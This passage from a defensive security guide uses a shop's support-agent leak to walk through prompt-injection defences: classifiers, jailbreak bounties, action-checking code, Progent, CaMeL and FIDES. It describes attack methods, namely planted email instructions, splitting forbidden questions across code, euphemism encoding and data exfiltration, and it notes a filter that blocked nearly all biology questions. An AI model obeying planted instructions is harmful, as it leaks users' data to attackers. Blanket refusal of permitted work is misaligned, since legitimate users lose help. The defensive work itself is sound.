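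Evidence from open-source projects suggests that outsiders' fixes are often wrong. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. Even when a report described a real bug, maintainers rejected about 34% of the proposed fixes. They also rejected about 33% of the technical claims, so a tester's account of the cause needs checking too.

The study also found that when reporters used AI to reproduce a bug, the odds that maintainers would confirm the report were more than twice as high. The odds were 42% higher when reporters used AI for diagnosis and 36% higher when they used it to suggest a fix, though the last result narrowly missed statistical significance. These associations concern whether the bug was real, so they provide little evidence about whether a suggested fix speeds up the repair.

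A wrong fix can be worse than none, because people stop looking for the problem once they think they have solved it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested language models on repairing AI-written code and found that 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new finding. Human repairs fail too, and Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the vulnerability.

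In the same invented example, wrong drafts can cancel out the time that correct ones save. Suppose the recipients lose three hours on each wrong draft before they notice the error and start again. If a third of the 30 draft rules are wrong, the total is 290 hours, compared with 300 hours without any drafts. If 40% are wrong, the drafts save no time. Reproduction steps and a confirmed cause save 180 hours either way, so a red team with limited time should finish those first.

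The last objection is that a tester who designed the fix isn't independent, because they have a reason to want it to pass the retest. In several organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, the same people attacked the system and recommended the repairs. One interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. Another said that his boss had hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win.

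Those are good reasons to keep testers at some distance from the developers and their managers. But they give little reason to object to an outside red team suggesting a fix in its report, as long as the team neither builds the fix nor approves its own design.

The advice to include a fix also has less support than you might expect from how often it is given. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who use AI to find flaws send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, but they say they deduced this and haven't tested it against their records. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping proposed fixes separate from the observed failure and naming a person to answer questions and rerun tests. A named contact would help the shop, because an engineer who doubts the suspected cause could ask the tester before spending an afternoon on it.

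A sensible division of labour is for the tester to propose a cause, an interim block and a closing test, and for the owner to choose the fix. The three proposals mostly require understanding how the attack works, which the tester has just spent days learning. Choosing the fix requires knowing the code and the customers who depend on it.

The interim block can be crude because it is temporary. If the shop holds the agent's emails to unfamiliar addresses for approval, the worst likely result is that some customers wait longer for an answer. SpecterOps likewise recommends closing a serious attack route with a quick configuration change while the owner works on a longer structural repair. The block also gives the orders team more time to find a fix that keeps gift returns working. Some products now turn findings into such blocks automatically, although someone still has to decide whether to switch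 them on.

The closing test should describe the behaviour that must stop, without prescribing how to stop it. For the shop, a call with the agent's credentials must not return another customer's name, address or purchases. The orders team could meet that requirement by adding a separate lookup for gift returns, which takes an order number and reports only whether the item can be returned. The red team would never have proposed this design, but it can test it as easily as its own suggestion. Since it didn't choose the design, the red team has no stake in whether the design passes.

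This leaves the security team with less to do, but the team still checks that the owner has accepted the finding, tracks the deadline and asks a manager to sign for any remaining risk. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper, argues that an exercise without this kind of follow-up is "performative". If the model developer is the only possible owner, the security team should also record that the interim block has no end date, so that nobody later mistakes it for a leftover and removes it.

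## Filters that read what goes in and comes out

The shop could put a filter in front of its agent on the day the report arrives, well before the orders team changes the lookup. A filter is usually a smaller model than the one it protects, and it only labels the text it receives.

### From text to a decision

Whoever installs a filter chooses which text it checks. An input filter checks the user's message and, in an agent, can also check each document or tool result before it reaches the model. An output filter checks what the model writes. An exchange filter checks the user's message and the model's reply together, which helps when the reply looks harmless without the question.

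The filter's network turns the text into a long list of numbers, and many filters then calculate a score from that list:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* and *b* are weights the filter learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means the text resembles examples labelled as harmful. The score is a probability only if the filter's makers have calibrated it, so that, for example, about 80% of texts that score 0.8 are harmful. That calibration holds only for traffic similar to the texts they used for it.

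Someone then sets thresholds. The shop might let the agent read any email that scores below 0.5, hold those between 0.5 and 0.9 for staff to review, and block the rest. A developer with several models can also redirect a request to a weaker one, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

A product can have many thresholds. The filter in *PGuard* (2026) has separate ones for each category of harm, and for questions and answers. With *OpenGuardrails* (2025), an open-source platform, a deployer can set the sensitivity separately for each request. The shop could use this to filter mail from unknown addresses more strictly.

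### Checking a reply while the model writes it

An input filter can finish before the model starts. Output is harder to check because chat products show each word as the model produces it. The product can hold back the reply until the filter has checked all of it, but then the user looks at an empty screen. A filter that runs after the full reply is shown is too late to stop the user from reading it.

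A streaming filter therefore produces a new score after every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an open filter whose previous version read the whole text and then wrote out a label, as a chatbot writes an answer. Doing this after every token of a reply would take far too much computation. The new version applies a scoring formula like the one above to the network's internal numbers. These depend only on the text so far, so the filter can score every partial reply in a single pass.

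When the score crosses the threshold, the application stops the reply, but it can't take back what it has already shown. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often harmful text gets out this way, using about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. When their output filter caught a reply, they cut it at the token where the score crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the part before the cut was already harmful.

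The software that stops the reply can also fail. During the same project, an implementation error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged a reply, which made it seem that one tester had beaten the filter completely. Testing the filter on its own wouldn't have revealed the error.

An agent's tool calls are easier to check in this respect because nobody is watching them appear. The shop's code can wait for the complete outgoing email and score it before sending it.

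### Four kinds of filter

| Kind | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Code searches for fixed words or formats, such as card numbers | Fast, cheap and predictable | Misses anything reworded |
| Small trained classifier | A model learns from thousands of labelled examples | Fast, and often the most accurate | A new policy means new examples and retraining |
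| Language model with a written policy | A model reads the policy and the text, then gives a verdict | Anyone can edit the policy | Slower, more expensive, and open to manipulation by the text it reads |
| Probe | A scoring formula reads the main model's internal activations | Costs almost nothing extra | Only someone who runs the main model can use it |

Pattern rules are a poor defence against planted instructions, but they work well on data with a fixed format. If the shop's order numbers all follow the same format, a pattern rule could hold back any outgoing email that contains more than five of them.

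A probe is a filter that reuses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. On roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teaming, their probe performed almost as well as a filter built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The shop can't use a probe, because the activations stay on the developer's servers.

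### An open filter with a written policy

One filter the shop could run itself is gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a research preview, and the October 2025 release still appears to be current. It handles only text, comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, and has a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

The deployer gives the model a policy and a piece of text. The shop's policy might forbid emails that ask the assistant to retrieve someone else's orders or send order data to a third party. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that puts the policy in the system message and makes the reply end in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The shop's code can act on that word, and an engineer can read the reasoning before it, although OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material.

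OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. These figures look worse than they are because each test applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on all of them. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, the models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%. F1 is high only when a filter catches most harmful texts and most of the texts it flags are harmful. Neither test covers planted instructions in customer emails, so the shop would have to label some of its own mail to find out how well the filter works on them.

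The filter also reads the attacker's email, which could contain instructions for the filter. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a user message could make its models say "access granted" when the system message told them not to. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the figures may not carry over to filtering. Still, the shop should check what happens when an email ends with a note claiming that it has already passed review.

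OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model can be too slow to check everything on a large platform. Inside OpenAI, small, fast classifiers select content for a similar reasoning model to review. In some recent launches, this safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing. Speed matters less for the shop because its customers won't notice if an email is delayed by a few seconds.

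A deployer with modest hardware could consider Shieldstral, which runs on a single 16 GB graphics card, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). It takes a policy written as a plain-language yes-or-no question and gives a calibrated score that the deployer could compare with a threshold. Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches models up to seven times its size on text, but it is only at version 1.0 and in public preview.

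### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of filters that a company built to protect its own models. Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop people from using universal jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

They began with a constitution, a written list of forbidden and allowed content. In the chemical version, forbidden content includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes household chemicals and school chemistry. The allowed content helps the filter learn that most talk of chemistry is harmless.

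The team then used the constitution to make training data. A model that had not been given the usual training to refuse wrote questions and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these, wrapped them in known jailbreaks and generated new attacks. It then added harmless text from contractors and trained an input filter and a streaming output filter on the combined data. The output filter learned to predict from each partial reply whether the complete reply would be harmful.

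The paper covers two systems, and some of its best-known results come from each. The earlier one was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside red teamers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

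In a sample of prompts from this exercise, about 14% of attacks got past the model's own safety training. An input filter cut this to 2%, and input and output filters together cut it to 0.5%. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat product, too much for practical use.

For the later system, the team built filters from a smaller model, wrote a much longer list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. They searched for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from a public dataset. The success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

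Those are good results, but people spent those thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this more practical version. The refusal figure is also rough, since 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only 19. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak, so this one presumably came from a later round.

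### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the older design, which filters inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could get a forbidden question past the input filter by splitting it across the functions of a computer program and having the model reassemble it. An attacker could also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output filter received what looked like a reply about cooking. An exchange filter checks the prompt and reply together, so it can connect them, but theirs cost 50% more to run than the older pair of filters.

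To reduce compute, a first filter that needs little of it reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second filter that needs more. The first filter can have many false positives because each one leads only to a closer check. In the final version, the first filter is a probe on the main model, and the second is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, so a harmful exchange with a harmless opening would train the probe to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop a reply.

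For exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines the two raw scores, which are the values before σ squeezes them:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 0.65, which σ turns into a score of about 0.66. The classifier alone would have scored the exchange at 0.27. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes.

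Red teamers attacked four versions, trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious breaks found | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
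| Exchange filter | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The researchers also ran it for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, in which a filter logs what it would block but blocks nothing. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a closer check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

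The gain in security is less certain. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break and no universal jailbreak. If it had been as easy to break as the older filters, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of one or none. The testers' skill and the rewards also varied between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front, although they needed a lot of work and automated tools.

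Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older filters. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two versions before it.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic says that Fable 5's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its filters block on purpose, also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a plainly harmful request normally scores 0.9. If the filter blocks everything above 0.7, an attacker has to disguise the request well enough to lower its score by 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 increases the required drop to 0.6. With the lower threshold, a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests that were harmless anyway.

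These filters also block some ordinary work that resembles an attack. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools already find, although it would prefer to allow many of them.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked nearly all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, because the company thought misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the filter. Redirects to a weaker model fell by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

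Raising a filter's threshold lets through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. Retraining can avoid this if the filter gets better at telling the two apart. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful biology requests, but it gives no detection rates for the old and new filters, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting more harmful requests through.

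### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Consider a service that receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. It therefore blocks 95 attacks and misses 5. It also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,900 requests, which is about 1,000. The share of blocks that are correct is

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Even if a filter correctly allows 99.9% of legitimate requests, ten of every eleven requests it blocks are legitimate, because there are almost 10,000 legitimate requests for each attack.

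A stricter threshold blocks at a lower score, so it catches more attacks but makes this share worse. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows show invented but plausible settings of the same filter.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False positive rate | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | About 100 | 44% |
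| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Stricter | 99% | 1% | 1 | About 10,000 | 1% |

Moving from the middle to the stricter setting stops four more attacks a day but also blocks about 9,000 more legitimate requests, or about 2,250 for each extra attack stopped. That could be worth it if each attack might help someone build a weapon, but hardly if each one only produced rude text.

Adding a second, slower filter improves this trade-off. Suppose the strict setting sends the requests it flags to the second filter instead of blocking them. If the second filter blocks 98 of the 99 attacks and clears 95% of the legitimate requests, the service would block only about 500 legitimate requests. That is better on both counts than the middle setting, and the slower filter would have to read only about 1% of the traffic.

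The number of blocked emails also affects what should happen to them. At two minutes each, reviewing the 1,095 blocks from the middle setting would take more than 36 hours of staff time every day. If the shop gets 2,000 emails a day, the same 0.1% comes to two legitimate emails, which an employee can easily read, so the shop should hold suspicious emails for review instead of rejecting them.

### A filter on the support agent

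A filter designed for harmful content may do much worse on planted instructions. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, caught 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of legitimate cases. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The 54% is a rough figure because AgentDojo's four settings contain just 35 such instructions in total. The gap makes sense, because a planted instruction to forward an order history, for example, contains nothing violent, hateful or illegal.

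If the shop's filter also caught 54% of planted emails, and the ones it missed were no more likely than the rest to fool the agent, the leak rate would fall from 35% to about 16% per email. Someone who sent five emails would succeed at least once about 58% of the time, compared with 88% before. However, the missed emails may well be more likely to fool the agent, since a polite and plausible email could be better at both passing the filter and persuading the agent. The filter would also hold about 200 legitimate emails a day.

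A filter with a policy written for this attack would probably do better. But some legitimate requests look much like the attack, such as gift returns or a customer asking the shop to send a receipt to their sister. A policy strict enough to catch every disguised attack would also hold these requests, while a looser one could miss an attacker who writes like an ordinary customer.

An output filter on the agent's outgoing mail would have trouble spotting the leaked email, because it contains a name, an address and a list of purchases, as every normal order confirmation does. It is a leak because of who receives it, and the text alone doesn't reveal that. The planted instruction could also tell the agent to encode the data or spread it over several messages.

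If the shop also gave the filter the ticket and the recipient's address, the filter could only estimate whether the two addresses match, which a line of ordinary code can determine exactly. The filter is still useful for catching what the shop can't state as an exact rule, such as a new kind of manipulation in the incoming mail. Each email it holds may also warn the staff that someone is trying to manipulate the system.

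## Rules that limit what an agent can do

The easiest response to the leak is to tell the agent in the system prompt to email order data only to the customer who placed the order. But nothing forces the model to follow that instruction, and a planted instruction in the customer's email can override it.

An action rule runs in the shop's own code, so it applies whatever the model decides. If a planted instruction makes the model propose a different recipient, the code still compares that recipient with the address on file.

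In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP advises developers to have the systems that carry out requests decide whether an action is allowed, rather than the model. It also advises them to check every request, a principle called complete mediation. Developers can easily break this principle by forgetting a tool. An email plugin they tried and dropped may still be available to the agent, and a rule on the current email tool won't cover it.

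For one planted email, the chance of a leak is the chance that the model proposes the harmful call multiplied by the chance that the check lets it through. A filter lowers the chance of a leak, but a correct rule makes it zero, even if the model always obeys the attacker.

### One tool call, from proposal to decision

Suppose the model proposes to email an order history. Before the email is sent, the check reads the name of the tool and its arguments (the recipients, subject and message). It also needs the identity of the person the agent is working for, which has to come from the shop's login system, not from the model.

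The check may also depend on where each argument came from. An address that the code fetched from the order system and one that the model copied from an incoming email can look equally ordinary, but only the first comes from an authoritative source.

The check then makes one of four decisions.

| Decision | Example at the shop | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The reply goes to the address on the order | The message may still be wrong or rude |
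| Deny | The agent asks for another customer's orders | A legitimate but unusual request fails |
| Alter | The code replaces the proposed recipient with the address on the order | The customer may get a puzzling email, and staff may not notice the attack |
| Hold | A large refund waits for an employee | Someone has to read it |

After a denial, the code can return the reason to the model so that the model can continue with the rest of the ticket. The shop should also log the denial, since few legitimate tickets will lead the agent to request someone else's records.

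### The rule for the support agent

The shop's rule could look like this in pseudocode:

```
check(call, ticket):
    customer = ticket.verified_customer   # from the login, never from the model
    order    = ticket.open_order

    if customer is missing or order.customer != customer:
        return HOLD

    if call.tool == "look_up_orders":
        if call.customer == customer: return ALLOW
        return DENY

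    if call.tool == "send_email":
        if call.all_recipients == [order.email]: return ALLOW
        return DENY

    if call.tool == "refund":
        if call.order == order and order.refunded + call.amount <= LIMIT:
            return ALLOW
        return HOLD

    return DENY
```

The recipient list includes CC and BCC addresses, because otherwise an attacker could have the agent email the right customer and copy in an outsider. The last line blocks any tool not named in the rule. If someone connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the tool won't work, and the shop will notice that sooner than it would notice a tool that works for everyone.

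Suppose an attacker opens an account, buys something cheap and logs in, so that the ticket has a verified customer and an open order. The attacker's message contains the red team's instruction to look up another customer, Maria, and send her orders to an outside address, and the model obeys it completely.

The model first proposes a lookup of Maria's orders. The code denies the call because Maria isn't the customer on the ticket. The model then proposes an email to the outside address, and the code denies that too, because the address isn't the one on the order. Finally, the model writes to the attacker's own address. The code allows this email, but it can't contain Maria's purchases because the model never received them. If the shop repeated this 40 times, the model would obey the attacker every time but leak nothing.

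The rule interferes with some honest requests. A customer who wants a receipt sent to their sister has to forward it themselves, which seems a minor inconvenience. People returning gifts have no order of their own, so their tickets go to an employee until the shop adds a rule for the separate gift-return lookup.

An attacker can also do harm within the rule. Someone might persuade the agent to refund a parcel by falsely claiming that it arrived broken. The code allows the refund because the money goes to the right customer for the right order and stays under the limit. The order system doesn't record whether the parcel was broken. With a limit of £50, an attacker with 100 orders could take up to £5,000, so the shop would also want a daily limit on total refunds. OWASP recommends rate limits of this kind to reduce the damage, but doesn't count them as prevention.

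The email rule also works only if the agent can't change the customer's address. If the shop later gives the agent a tool for updating customers' details, an attacker who gets into Maria's account for a minute could have the agent replace her address and then send everything to the new one. The shop would have to revise the email rule when it adds the tool.

### Permission rules that change with the task

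The shop's agent does one job, so one fixed rule is enough. A general assistant is harder to restrict because the actions it should take depend on the request. Sending email is right when the user asks it to write to Alice, but suspicious when the user asks only for a summary of unread mail.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new set of rules for each task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as "send a chat message only if the recipient is alice". Rules that forbid a tool take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default it then returns an error message with the reason, but a rule can also stop the agent or ask the user.

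A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading mail and posting messages. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

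The model that updates the rules may fall for this instruction and propose to allow outgoing email as well. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once, does this by looking for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* blocks. If there is one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. The proposal to allow outgoing email would be an expansion, however persuasive the planted text was.

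Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo's attacks against agents that handle banking, travel, chat and office work. The agent and the model that wrote the rules were both GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Setting | What happens to the rules during a task | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | There are no rules | 39.9% |
| Fixed policy | The first rules stay in place | 2.5% |
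| Approve everything | All proposed changes take effect | 1.0% |
| Refuse expansions | Only changes that tighten the rules take effect | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Human review | A person checks the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first rules, which the model wrote before it had read anything hostile. Approving every change to the rules worked better than leaving them unchanged, presumably because many of the changes made them stricter.

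On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules brought the rate to 0%. Progent also helped stronger models, cutting the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

According to the paper, agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before, or marginally fewer, with every expansion approved. An agent that can't get approval for an expansion will fail at tasks like the to-do list, where it learns which tools it needs only after it has started.

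These results don't carry over to the shop, because Shi, He and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that attacks arrive only in what the agent reads later. At the shop, the person making the request may be the attacker. If a model wrote the rules from the planted email, it could allow both Maria's orders and an outside address because the task appears to require them. The shop needs what Progent calls a generic policy, which people write in advance. This policy applies before any rules for the task, and those rules can't allow a call that it forbids.

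### Tracking where data came from

Permission rules check each call separately, so they can miss an attack in which every call looks normal but the agent has filled one of them with the wrong data. Some researchers therefore track data as it moves through the agent.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that uses two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material, such as web pages and emails, but can't call any tools. Hostile text in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan.

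An attacker who cannot change an agent's plan could still change the data that a step uses. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, and an attacker has edited the notes. The agent would follow the user's plan but send the report to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter, the program that runs the plan, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. A policy could block sending a confidential report to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit.

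*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Shi, He and colleagues object that agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL and that developers have to rebuild the agent to use it. They are comparing CaMeL with their own system, but the second point is clear from the design, since a product with one model would need two and an interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a language whose features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

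The shop could adopt the design only if it treated customers' emails as untrusted data and wrote the request itself. The privileged model would get a task such as "answer this ticket", while the quarantined model would read the email and sort it into one of a fixed set of categories, such as delivery, return or refund. The attacker could still choose the category, but couldn't add a lookup of Maria's orders to the task.

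*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data by whether it is trustworthy and how confidential it is. In the simplest version, the whole conversation takes on the label of whatever the agent reads. Once the agent has read an untrusted web page, the system treats everything that follows as untrusted and blocks sensitive tools. This is safe, but it can stop an agent from doing much after its first search. At the shop, every ticket starts with an untrusted email, so a ban on sending mail after reading untrusted text would block every reply.

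FIDES avoids some of this by storing a result in a variable when adding it to the conversation would make the label more restrictive. The model sees only the variable's name, and can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. If a task requires information about the contents, FIDES can let the model inspect them through constrained decoding, which limits the answer to a set form such as yes or no. That leaves an attacker little room to pass on an instruction. The drawback, as Shi, He and colleagues note, is that someone has to label the data sources beforehand.

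Labels can catch leaks that no text filter would recognise. Suppose the shop labels each order record with the people who may receive it. An email that draws on one record from Anna and one from Maria may go only to people on both lists:

{Anna} ∩ {Maria} = ∅

Nobody may receive text that carries both customers' labels, even if the agent has encoded Maria's address or translated it into French. However, once the model has read both records, everything it writes carries both labels, so even a plain thank-you note to Anna is blocked. The shop doesn't need these labels for its support agent, which should never read two customers' records at once, but it might need them for an agent that investigates mixed-up deliveries.

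### Isolation and limits on network traffic

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, services and network addresses a program can reach. The shop could run its agent in a sandbox that can reach only the order system, the mail server and the model developer's service. OWASP's 2026 guidance suggests sandboxes partly because they make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

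This wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the stolen data left through the mail server, which the agent has to reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the same example, in which a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email full of sensitive data. Only a check on the individual call can detect the wrong recipient, because the connection itself is permitted.

Isolation is more useful for routes that the tool check doesn't cover. When Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, it can't control functions built into the agent that bypass the proxy. If one of those functions can load web pages, a planted instruction could get the agent to put order data into a web address. A network limit would block the request even if nobody at the shop knew the function existed.

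Some designs also isolate applications from each other. Shi, He and colleagues describe IsolateGPT as asking the user to confirm before data passes between applications or before an action that can't be undone. That could suit a personal assistant that rarely needs to combine data from a bank account and a calendar. The shop's agent copies data from the order system into an email on nearly every ticket, so staff would get confirmation requests all day.

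### Human approval

OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions. One of its scenarios resembles the shop's leak: a hostile email gets an assistant to search its owner's inbox and forward sensitive information. OWASP suggests giving the assistant only tools that read mail, limiting its account to read-only access, or having the user press "send" on every message. The first two suggestions would make the shop's support agent unable to do its job, which requires sending replies.

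Having an employee approve every reply before it goes out would be safe but would take a lot of staff time. If the shop gets 2,000 emails a day and each reply takes one minute to check, approval takes more than 33 hours of work a day. If the rule holds only 2% of replies for approval, checking them takes 40 minutes.

People who see too many requests may also stop reading them. Progent's "approve everything" setting imitates such a user, and attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time, compared with 0% under careful review. Approval added little in that test because the rules had already blocked most of what an attacker could ask for. However, the benchmark's attackers weren't trying to wear down a reviewer. Shi, He and colleagues also tested an attack that exploits users' mistakes, and found that Progent still reduced its success substantially.

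The shop can reduce the harm from careless approvals by always denying calls that no customer legitimately needs, such as a lookup of a stranger's order history. If an employee then approves a held refund without reading it, the shop loses some money but doesn't expose Maria's address. Holding a call makes sense when a person can learn something the code can't, for example by looking at a photo of the broken parcel.

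The approval screen should show the recipient, the amount and the reason for the hold, all taken from the shop's own systems rather than the agent's summary, because an attacker who can influence the agent's actions can probably influence how it describes them. The approver has to be an employee. A personal assistant can let its user approve actions, but here the user may be the attacker.

Approval seems to work best when it is rare. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed a decision, because the solver could accept the rest automatically.

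### Containment in OWASP's 2026 Top 10

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, a ranked list of security risks. Prompt injection is still first. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for a system that can take damaging actions when its model goes wrong, rose from sixth place to third. The 2025 edition traces excessive agency to unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions and too much freedom to act alone. The shop's agent had at least two of these problems, since its lookup covered every customer and it sent email without review.

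Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in the project's announcement that security must be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled (OWASP, 2026). He recommends "putting enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list itself includes similar advice that designers should assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and should restrict both what the model may do and where its output may go.

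This edition is the first to use incident data in the ranking. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security vendor Mend.io, reports that practitioners' votes counted for 75% and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents for the other 25%. On incidents alone, prompt injection wouldn't have made the list. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases become public. Another possible reason is that people record attacks by their results, so they would probably record the shop's leak as a disclosure of customer data. Excessive agency ranked high in both the votes and the incident data, so the case for restricting what agents can do doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

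Mend.io also notes that the list covers models as components of applications. For models that can call tools and remember earlier sessions, OWASP directs readers to a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. The shop's agent falls mainly under that second list.

OWASP's announcement also introduces the Agent Control Standard, which was donated to OWASP to extend its guidance towards runtime enforcement. A common standard could save deployers from writing the same kind of check differently for every agent product. The announcement includes no test results for the standard.

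### Whether the rules are too much work

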